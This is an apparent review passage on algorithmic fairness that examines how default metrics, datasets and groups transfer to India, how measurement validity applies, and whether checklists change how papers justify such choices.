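The fullest study of how fairness defaults fit a country outside the West is *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021). It draws on interviews with 36 researchers, activists and lawyers, 24 of them living in India, who had 10 to 30 years' experience of working with marginalised communities or on social justice. It also analyses AI systems in use in India, policy documents and news reports.

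They list seven characteristics along which Indian systems might discriminate, together with proxies, which are other facts in the data that can reveal the characteristic. Gender, and gender identity and sexual orientation, are on the list with these five:

| Characteristic | Groups and approximate size | Examples of proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Caste | Dalits 17%, Adivasis 8%, Other Backward Classes 40% | Surname, occupation, neighbourhood |
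| Religion | Hindus 80%, Muslims 14%, others 6% | Name, clothing, spending on beef or pork |
| Class | 30% live below the poverty line | Language, literacy, type of phone |
| Disability | At least 5% to 8% | Speech patterns, use of assistive devices |
| Ethnicity | People from the north-east, 4% | Facial features, mother tongue, home state |

An audit of an Indian lender that compared only men with women could find equal approval rates even if the lender turned away most Dalit applicants. Dalits are treated as lowest in the caste system, which ranks people by birth.

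The four-fifths rule can also miss disparate impact by caste if it uses the majority group, rather than the group with the highest rate, as the comparison. The three disadvantaged caste categories together make up about 65% of the population. Suppose a lender approves 30% of them and 60% of everyone else. The original rule divides the lower rate by the higher one and gives 0.5, a warning sign. The version that Watkins and colleagues criticise divides the minority's rate by the majority's and gives 2.0, which would indicate no disparate impact.

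Many people are missing from the data. At the time of the study, about half of Indians had no internet access, and women, rural communities and Adivasis were the most likely to be excluded. A fairness metric computed on an app's users compares groups only among people who use the app. Several interviewees also worried about apps that map unsafe areas for the police. They said that middle-class users supplied most of the reports and tended to mark Dalit, Muslim and slum areas as unsafe.

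Fair allocation is also understood differently in India. Nearly everyone interviewed mentioned the constitutional quotas known as reservations, which set aside public places for marginalised communities, as a possible approach to algorithmic fairness. Such quotas can conflict with the usual metrics. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to a marginalised community, and 30 of the 100 available places are set aside for them. If they win only those 30 places, their selection rate is 30%, while the rate for everyone else is 70 in 900, or about 8%. This violates demographic parity, and the ratio of the two rates, 0.26, is below the four-fifths threshold, which suggests discrimination against the other applicants, even though the system is doing what Indian policy intends. Sambasivan and colleagues note that quotas are legal and common in India, whereas the US Supreme Court has banned various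 kinds.

These findings are strong evidence that the usual choices leave out what matters in India, but weaker evidence of the harm that results. The team interviewed experts about affected communities, and chose those experts partly through personal contacts. Many of the harms the paper lists, such as facial recognition that works less well for some castes, come from interviews and secondary sources. Sambasivan and colleagues did not test an Indian system under both a default metric and a local one to see who gained or lost. They do cite studies that document caste discrimination in job applications and agricultural loans. Those studies show that caste is the right thing to check, but not how often software discriminates by it.

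Using local data doesn't guarantee a good fit. The developers of a Western facial recognition system used by police stations in eight Indian states tried to reduce its bias by retraining it on photographs of Bollywood and regional film stars, who are overwhelmingly fair-skinned and able-bodied. Sambasivan and colleagues also warn that a better-fitting metric could be "window dressing" if people have no way to challenge a decision. One interviewee described blind passengers who wanted to pay a ride-sharing driver electronically. The driver insisted on cash and left, and the passengers had no way to report it.

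### When the same test measures something else

A metric can be lawful and compare the right groups but still give a misleading number if the records don't describe the people named in them. Interviewees in India described several ways this happens. Women often borrow phones, so an app that identifies people by phone number may combine two people's behaviour. Heads of households, who are usually men, sometimes answer surveys on women's behalf, and the answers are recorded as the women's own.

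Loans are the clearest example. One researcher found that women took out and repaid loans in the names of male relatives because they expected credit scores to be biased against them. Suppose there are 100 loans in men's names, but women took out 20 of them. If 60 of the 80 men and 19 of the 20 women repay, men's recorded repayment rate is 79%, but their true rate is 75%. A model trained on these records would overestimate how likely men are to repay, and a test of equalized odds between men and women would check the model against the same faulty records.

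Proxies change their meaning too. American postcodes often indicate race because of past segregation, but many Indian ones contain both slums and expensive houses. Skin tone is only weakly related to caste or ethnicity in India, so a test that compares lighter and darker faces might miss differences by caste. Researchers often measure skin tone with the Fitzpatrick scale, which was originally for classifying sensitivity to ultraviolet light, and interviewees said that it does not cover the range of Indian skin tones well. A proxy may not transfer even within one country. One interviewee said that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai, but that in a village its owner may be the richest person around.

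Translating a bias test for language models can break it. Zhang and colleagues warn that grammatical gender in languages such as Spanish and French changes how bias appears. WinoBias, for example, contains pairs of sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her" and the same sentence with "him". The test depends on the English words "doctor" and "nurse" not revealing anyone's sex, because a model could otherwise use grammar to work out whom "her" refers to.

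Some English tests of gender bias use pairs of sentences that mention two people and differ only in whether a pronoun is "he" or "she". A Spanish translator has to write *el doctor* or *la doctora*, so if only one of the two people is a woman, a model can tell whom "she" refers to by grammar alone. The translated test would then partly measure whether the model knows Spanish. Finnish has one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so the two sentences become identical, the gap between a model's answers to them is zero, and every model looks perfectly fair.

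Stereotypes, like grammar, may need adapting when a test moves to another country. CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a similar one about another group, now has a French counterpart. Anyone who adapts such a test must decide whether to keep each item, change the group it names, or drop it, depending on which stereotypes exist in the new country. The number of items kept unchanged would show how much of the original test was specific to its first country. But even a careful translation covers only the groups in the original, so an Indian version would need new items about caste. Some template-based tests also draw on outside data such as US Department of Labor statistics, and an occupation held mostly by women in the United States may be held mostly by men elsewhere.

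The language of a test limits which users it covers. Sambasivan and colleagues report that only about 10% of Indians understand English, while 30 languages in India have more than a million speakers each. An English benchmark could accurately measure how a chatbot behaves towards that tenth of the population and leave out everyone else.

### What does transfer

Defenders of common metrics and methods can point out that many of them work in any country. The conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates is mathematical, so an Indian lender will face it whenever two castes repay at different rates. A researcher who learned this from American data already knows something useful about Indian lending before collecting data there.

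Some framing choices also transfer. All eight legal sources that Simson, Fabris and Kern compared protect race, religion, and sex or gender, so a team that checks for sex discrimination in a new country is probably checking a relevant attribute. The categories under an attribute more often fail to transfer. The African Charter and American lending law both protect race, but that does not make "Black" and "white" useful categories in both places.

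Selbst and colleagues accept that domain adaptation, which adjusts a model trained on one population for use on another, provides "a limited degree of portability". It treats a new setting as a change in the data's statistical pattern. That can be enough when the records mean the same thing in both places, as with classifiers moved between US states using the same census questions, though even those did not always stay fair. Domain adaptation cannot correct a loan record that names a man when a woman repaid the money, because nothing in the data marks the error.

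Buyl and De Bie count the lack of portability among eight inherent limits of AI fairness, but they still defend fairness methods as a valuable part of broader solutions. They argue that many of the limits come from fairness itself, so people who make decisions without software also face them. But they also cite research in which practitioners found fairness toolkits hard to adapt to their own systems, which suggests that reusing a method is often less convenient than its portability would imply.

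People in different countries also share some intuitions about fairness. Sambasivan and colleagues describe a study of children in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. In all seven countries, children came to dislike receiving less than another child. Dislike of receiving more than another child was more common in the West. A metric that shows when a group gets less than others therefore matches an intuition found in all seven countries, but the idea that an advantage is just as unfair to the people who hold it may be less widely accepted.

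## When is a default defensible, and what does a good justification contain?

A default is defensible when a paper claims only that one method beats another under the usual conditions, or when it proves a result that holds for any two groups. A default is not enough when a paper claims that a system treats people fairly, because that depends on who the people are, what their records mean and which mistakes hurt them. Researchers also have practical reasons for using defaults, and a reasonable standard of justification has to allow for them.

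### Why researchers take the usual choice

The strongest reason to use a default is probably that it makes results easier to compare. Researchers who test a new method on the Adult dataset can compare the result with hundreds of earlier ones, whereas those who test it on a local hospital's records have to rerun every rival method first.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how much machine learning as a whole relies on the same datasets. They used Papers With Code, an online catalogue that links papers to datasets and to tasks such as face recognition, to study 133 research communities, each working on one task. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. The median community scored 0.60 in 2020, and they estimated from a model that concentration had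 risen by about 0.11 since 2015.

In the median community, 57.8% of dataset uses in papers involved data made for a different task, even though 62.5% of the datasets in use came from researchers working on that community's own task. A shortage of datasets therefore doesn't explain the borrowing. Borrowing was most common in research on general methods (a median of 74.1%) and in computer vision (71.9%), and much rarer in language processing (27.4%). Only 7.49% of image-generation papers used data made for that purpose.

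Koch and colleagues counted how often datasets were used but did not record why researchers chose them. They could not separate researchers who adapted a borrowed dataset, for example by adding new labels, from those who took it unchanged, and they do not treat borrowing as a fault in itself. They do say that researchers have an incentive to use famous datasets, because good results on them bring credit even where a more specific dataset would be a better test. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) quotes a dataset curator on the "pressure to do well" on benchmarks. It also reports that people who build fairer datasets have no comparable benchmark to evaluate them against.

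Data on sensitive attributes are scarce for reasons beyond privacy law. Buyl and De Bie cite practitioners who find that people hesitate to share such data, most often because they doubt it will benefit them. Disclosing someone's sexual orientation or gender identity can also put them at risk of physical harm. Researchers therefore rely on existing datasets, in which someone else has already chosen the groups. Mickel notes that these datasets often do not record how each person's racial category was determined.

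Many methods also accept only two groups, so a researcher using one of them gains little from a dataset that records six racial groups. When Simson and colleagues compared seven bias-reduction methods on their 44 datasets, they had to convert all the data to a binary format so that every method would run. By default, their software does this by merging the values of a sensitive attribute into a majority and a minority. They add that most methods handle only one sensitive attribute at a time.

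Even software meant to widen researchers' choices makes some choices much easier than others. The package that Simson and colleagues built gives access to far more datasets than the popular toolkits, but it still needs default settings for missing values, prediction targets and groups. They describe these as "transparent baselines" that users can change. Users who keep them are still relying on defaults, though these are new and better documented.

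The evidence that reviewers rarely ask for reasons is indirect. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reprints questions from the NeurIPS author checklist. They cover whether a paper discusses its limitations, gives enough detail to reproduce the results, reports error bars and documents new datasets. None of them is about why the authors chose a metric or an existing dataset. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* found that, of 22 known problems in evaluating AI, the ACL checklist addresses eight and the NeurIPS checklist six.

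Putman and colleagues find no consensus about which fairness methods suit which contexts, so reviewers who wanted to ask for a justification would have no agreed standard to apply. Some reviewers do ask, including those whose objections led Majumder and Chakraborty's team to study metrics. No one appears to have counted how often reviewers ask, or to have asked fairness researchers why they left their reasons out.

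### What a default can support

Koch and colleagues give the best defence of shared benchmarks. Wealthy institutions pay to build the data, so others can take part at low cost. A single agreed measure shows whether a field is making progress, and researchers can judge a new method without waiting for slower assessment such as peer review. Some concentration is also healthy, because a community has to work with a dataset for a while to learn whether it is good. The faults of Adult and German Credit are well known partly because so many people have used them.

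A theory paper can justifiably leave its groups unspecified. The proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that calibration conflicts with balanced scores holds for any two groups with different base rates, so naming the groups would add nothing and might suggest that the result applied only to them. Wang's demand for reasons applies when an author goes further and recommends the same method for race, gender and age.

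When a paper gives no reason for its choice of data, readers can't tell whether the data match the aim of the experiment or how far its conclusions extend, though the missing reason does not show that the choice was bad, as Owie points out.

However, prior use is not quite enough to justify a dataset, even for a comparison of methods. *FFB* (2023) found that in some widely used fairness datasets, the gap between groups may be absent or may vary greatly between runs. If an ordinary classifier shows a gap of 2 points in one run and 9 in the next, a new method that leaves a gap of 4 may have had no effect, and readers could not tell this from citations to earlier papers that used the same dataset.

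The larger risk is that readers take a comparison as evidence about use. Koch and colleagues write that companies increasingly use benchmark results to judge whether an algorithm is ready to deploy. A good score on 1994 incomes is no evidence about a hospital's patients. How much justification a paper owes therefore depends on what it claims:

| Claim | What a default can do | What the paper should add |
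|---|---|---|
| A theorem holds for any two groups | Abstract groups are appropriate | The assumptions, such as unequal base rates |
| A new method beats older ones | Usual data and metrics make the results comparable | Evidence that the data contain a stable gap, and that the ranking holds on other data |
| A system is fair, or fairer, in use | Very little | A justification specific to that use |

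Papers on new methods often move from the second claim to the third in their introduction or conclusion, when they recommend the method for lending or hiring. Researchers can either add the extra justification the third claim needs or drop the recommendation.

### Measurement validity

The most useful framework for a claim about use comes from the social sciences. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) first distinguish a construct from its measure. A construct, such as need for care, risk of reoffending or fairness, cannot be observed directly. Researchers infer it from things they can observe, and each inference rests on assumptions.

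Such assumptions can fail in ordinary ways. The system that calculates Universal Credit, a British benefit, measured monthly income by adding up the wages paid to a claimant over a rolling one-month period. A person with a monthly salary of £1,000 who was paid on 30 March and 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity, and stress that validity is a matter of degree. Three of them matter most for the choices discussed here:

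- Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. Medical costs fail this test as a measure of need, because they also reflect access to care.
- Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct that researchers have already validated.
- Consequential validity concerns what happens to people when someone acts on the measurements.

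Prior use is weak evidence that a default is sound, for the same reason that convergent validity, the agreement between measures of the same thing, can mislead. Scores from COMPAS would probably agree with those of other tools that treat arrests as crimes, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that this kind of agreement gives a false sense of security because the tools share the same fault. Similarly, ten papers that compute equalized odds from one flawed dataset may agree with one another and all be wrong.

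Fairness is a construct too, and people disagree about what it means. Jacobs and Wallach therefore read the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe as a disagreement about values, and argue that debating it through formulas hid the choice of values from the people most affected. They recommend that researchers state which understanding of fairness they are measuring.

Stating a value does not prove it is right, and asking the people affected may not settle the matter. Buyl and De Bie cite studies in which people disagreed about what makes an algorithm fair and gave opinions that depended heavily on whether the decision favoured them. But people can at least object to a value that has been stated.

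A good justification for a claim about use then has five parts:

1. The construct: which unfairness the paper is about, in plain words.
2. The link to the metric: how the number captures that unfairness, and what it leaves out.
3. The errors: who is harmed by each kind of mistake, and how badly.
4. The data: why these people, records and groups.
5. The scope: where the result should hold, and where it may not.

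### A justification for the care programme

Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples has 2,000 patients in each group instead of 100, with the same proportions. A paper about its system might include this invented passage:

> We ask whether the system overlooks patients who need extra care more often in group B than in group A. A patient needs extra care if a clinician who examined them would recommend a nurse. We compare true positive rates, because an overlooked patient goes without treatment. We do not compare false positive rates, because an unneeded place means only one short visit and keeps no one else out, since the programme has had free places all year. We use this hospital's own records because the system will run here. We compare these two groups because patients in group B see a doctor half as often, so the records may miss illness among them. To check this, clinicians examined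 400 patients recorded as healthy, 200 from each group, and found none who needed the programme. We regard a gap of ten percentage points as the most the hospital should accept, because in group B it would mean 40 more overlooked patients. Our results apply to this hospital under its present enrolment rules.

The passage takes fewer than 200 words, so a page limit is a poor excuse for leaving it out. The main burden is examining the 400 patients, which many teams would lack the resources to do. Jacobs and Wallach concede that checking validity can be time-consuming. Without the check, the passage would drop from step 4 to step 3 on the four-step scale for data, but readers would still know which assumption to question.

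The size of the study also matters. With 1,000 patients in need in group A and 400 in group B, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 5 points, which is narrow enough to test a ten-point limit. In the original example, with 50 patients in need in group A and 20 in group B, the margin would be about 21 points, and the paper could conclude almost nothing about the gap.

Several findings would overturn the justification. The most serious is hidden illness. Take 100 patients from group B, of whom the records show 20 as needing care and 80 as healthy. If 5% of those 80 are in fact ill, that adds 4 patients in need. The system picks them at the same 20% rate as other patients recorded as healthy, so the true positive rate becomes

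(16 + 0.2 × 4) / (20 + 4) = 16.8 / 24 = 70%.

That is ten points below group A's 80%, if group A's records are complete. A very small error in the records is therefore enough to reach the limit. Finding no cases among 200 patients makes a rate above about 1.5% unlikely, so the check supports the claim.

Showing that the records are equally accurate in both groups would not be enough. If 10% of the patients recorded as healthy in each group were ill, the true positive rate would be 41 in 55, or about 75%, in group A, and 17.6 in 28, or about 63%, in group B. Recorded need is rarer in group B, so at the same error rate a larger share of its sick patients go unrecorded.

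The reasoning about errors fails if the programme fills up. The system picks 82 of the 100 patients in each group, and 26 of those 82 do not need care. Once places are scarce, those 26 take places from patients who need care. The gap in true positive rates could still be zero, so a paper that reported only this gap would miss the harm.

The choice of groups could also be wrong. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health-care AI from 2020 to 2024 and found that 90% defined groups by legally protected characteristics. Only 19% used socioeconomic factors, 14% clinical factors and 5% health-system factors. They argue that this misses people whose risk arises from a particular setting. At this hospital, these might be new patients with short records. If the system overlooked half of the new patients in need, a comparison of groups A and B might never show it.

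### Guides, forms and selection tools

Researchers have built aids for choosing metrics, datasets and problem framings. For metrics, Barr and colleagues provide a flowchart that leads to a suggested metric through twelve criteria, covering how to assess a model, how to choose between models and whether the data are biased. Most of the benefit comes from making a team think about its context. The quality of the suggestion depends on the team's answers, though, and a general guide may suggest a metric that specialists reject, as Matos and colleagues reject equalized odds for clinical prediction. A paper that uses the flowchart should report the team's answers, because writing only "we followed the flowchart" amounts to an appeal to prior use.

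For racial categories, developers can explain their choices on Mickel's CIRCSheets. Mickel gives the example of a dataset whose developers want a "Black" category that will work in the United States, South Africa and Australia, and define it in the Australian sense, to mean Aboriginal people. If they don't write this down, an American team could use the dataset without knowing whom the label describes. A completed form would prevent that mistake, but it could not ensure that the developers had a good reason for their choice. Instead of making an argument about context, they could write "the data had only these categories", one of the five kinds of reason that Abdu and colleagues found.

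Simson and colleagues offer eight ready-made collections of datasets. Two aim for variety in how algorithms perform, three include only data with permissive licences, and three aim for geographic variety. They also studied which features of a dataset predict whether a bias-reduction method will work. How easily a model can guess the sensitive attribute from the other columns mattered for every method, while the gap in base rates between groups mattered a great deal for some and hardly at all for others. In a paper about methods, a researcher could use this finding to justify choosing two datasets where the attribute is easy to guess and two where it is hard.

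Algorithm Performance Spaces, developed for recommender systems, use a similar idea. Each dataset becomes a point whose coordinates are the scores of a fixed set of algorithms on that dataset. Two film datasets with different names may lie close together because the same algorithms do well on both, so testing on both adds little. Datasets that lie far apart make a more varied test. Owie's tool, FINALLY, uses such a space to propose sets of datasets that meet a researcher's conditions. In 420 test runs, every set it proposed met the conditions, and the strategies meant to produce varied sets did so. Owie says this shows technical consistency, not that the chosen sets are scientifically suitable.

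Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, look for a small subset of datasets that ranks models in nearly the same order as the full collection. One simple strategy keeps adding the dataset least like those already chosen. For time-series classification, the best strategy reached a correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking using five of the 112 datasets. For recommender systems, with 30 datasets, the strategies did little better than random selection, and the difference was usually not statistically significant. The strategies used only facts about datasets available before any model is tested, so the recommender result is not direct evidence against Algorithm Performance Spaces, which use test scores.

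A paper that claims a better method could cite such a result as evidence that its five datasets represent a larger collection, but it would still have to show that the collection is the right one. The result also covers only performance rankings. Five datasets might preserve a fairness ranking much less well, since Simson, Fabris and Kern found almost no agreement between fairness rankings on different versions of a single dataset.

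### Do forms change what papers write?

No study appears to have tested whether any of these aids changes the reasons fairness papers give. The nearest evidence concerns reproducibility checklists, where authors state whether they reported details such as their code, data and computing resources.

Early evidence on whether checklists help was mixed. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that when NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2019, 34% of reviewers said the answers were useful for evaluating the submission. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) found that submissions with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted at language-technology conferences, but this may be because careful authors write better papers. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) cites research that associates such checklists with better reporting of several technical details, but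 adds that most studies look at reporting, not at whether anyone could reproduce the results.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether checklists improve reporting. It used language models to check 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 for seven items, including open code, open data and a description of the hardware. For each item at each conference, it compared the yearly rate of improvement before and after the conference introduced a checklist or, in one case, an optional statement. Only 15 of the 35 trends became steeper, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.84). Open code rose from 13% to 69% of papers, but reporting had begun to improve before the checklists were introduced.

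Descriptions of hardware were the exception, and improved faster at all five conferences after the checklists were introduced. At NeurIPS, the yearly increase went from 0.8 percentage points to 11.7. Five of the seven trends at NeurIPS became steeper, compared with one of seven at AAAI. Five of seven could easily be chance, but the pooled result may hide an effect at NeurIPS, which has had its checklist longest. For ICML, only two years of data follow the checklist. Authors may also choose conferences partly by their requirements, which Coakley and colleagues could not control for.

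All seven items concern what researchers did, not why. The success with hardware may not carry over to reasons, because arguing for a metric takes more thought than naming a graphics card. Reasons would also be harder to count. Coakley and colleagues tried to use language models to detect whether papers stated their problem and their goal, but dropped both items because the models were not accurate enough.

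Stronger requirements may do more, since nearly every paper at ACL and EMNLP had a limitations section once the conferences made one mandatory. Coakley and colleagues suggest making code and data sharing the default and requiring authors who cannot share to say why. A similar rule for fairness papers would let authors keep the usual metric, dataset and groups but require them to state what the paper claims and why those choices are enough to support it.
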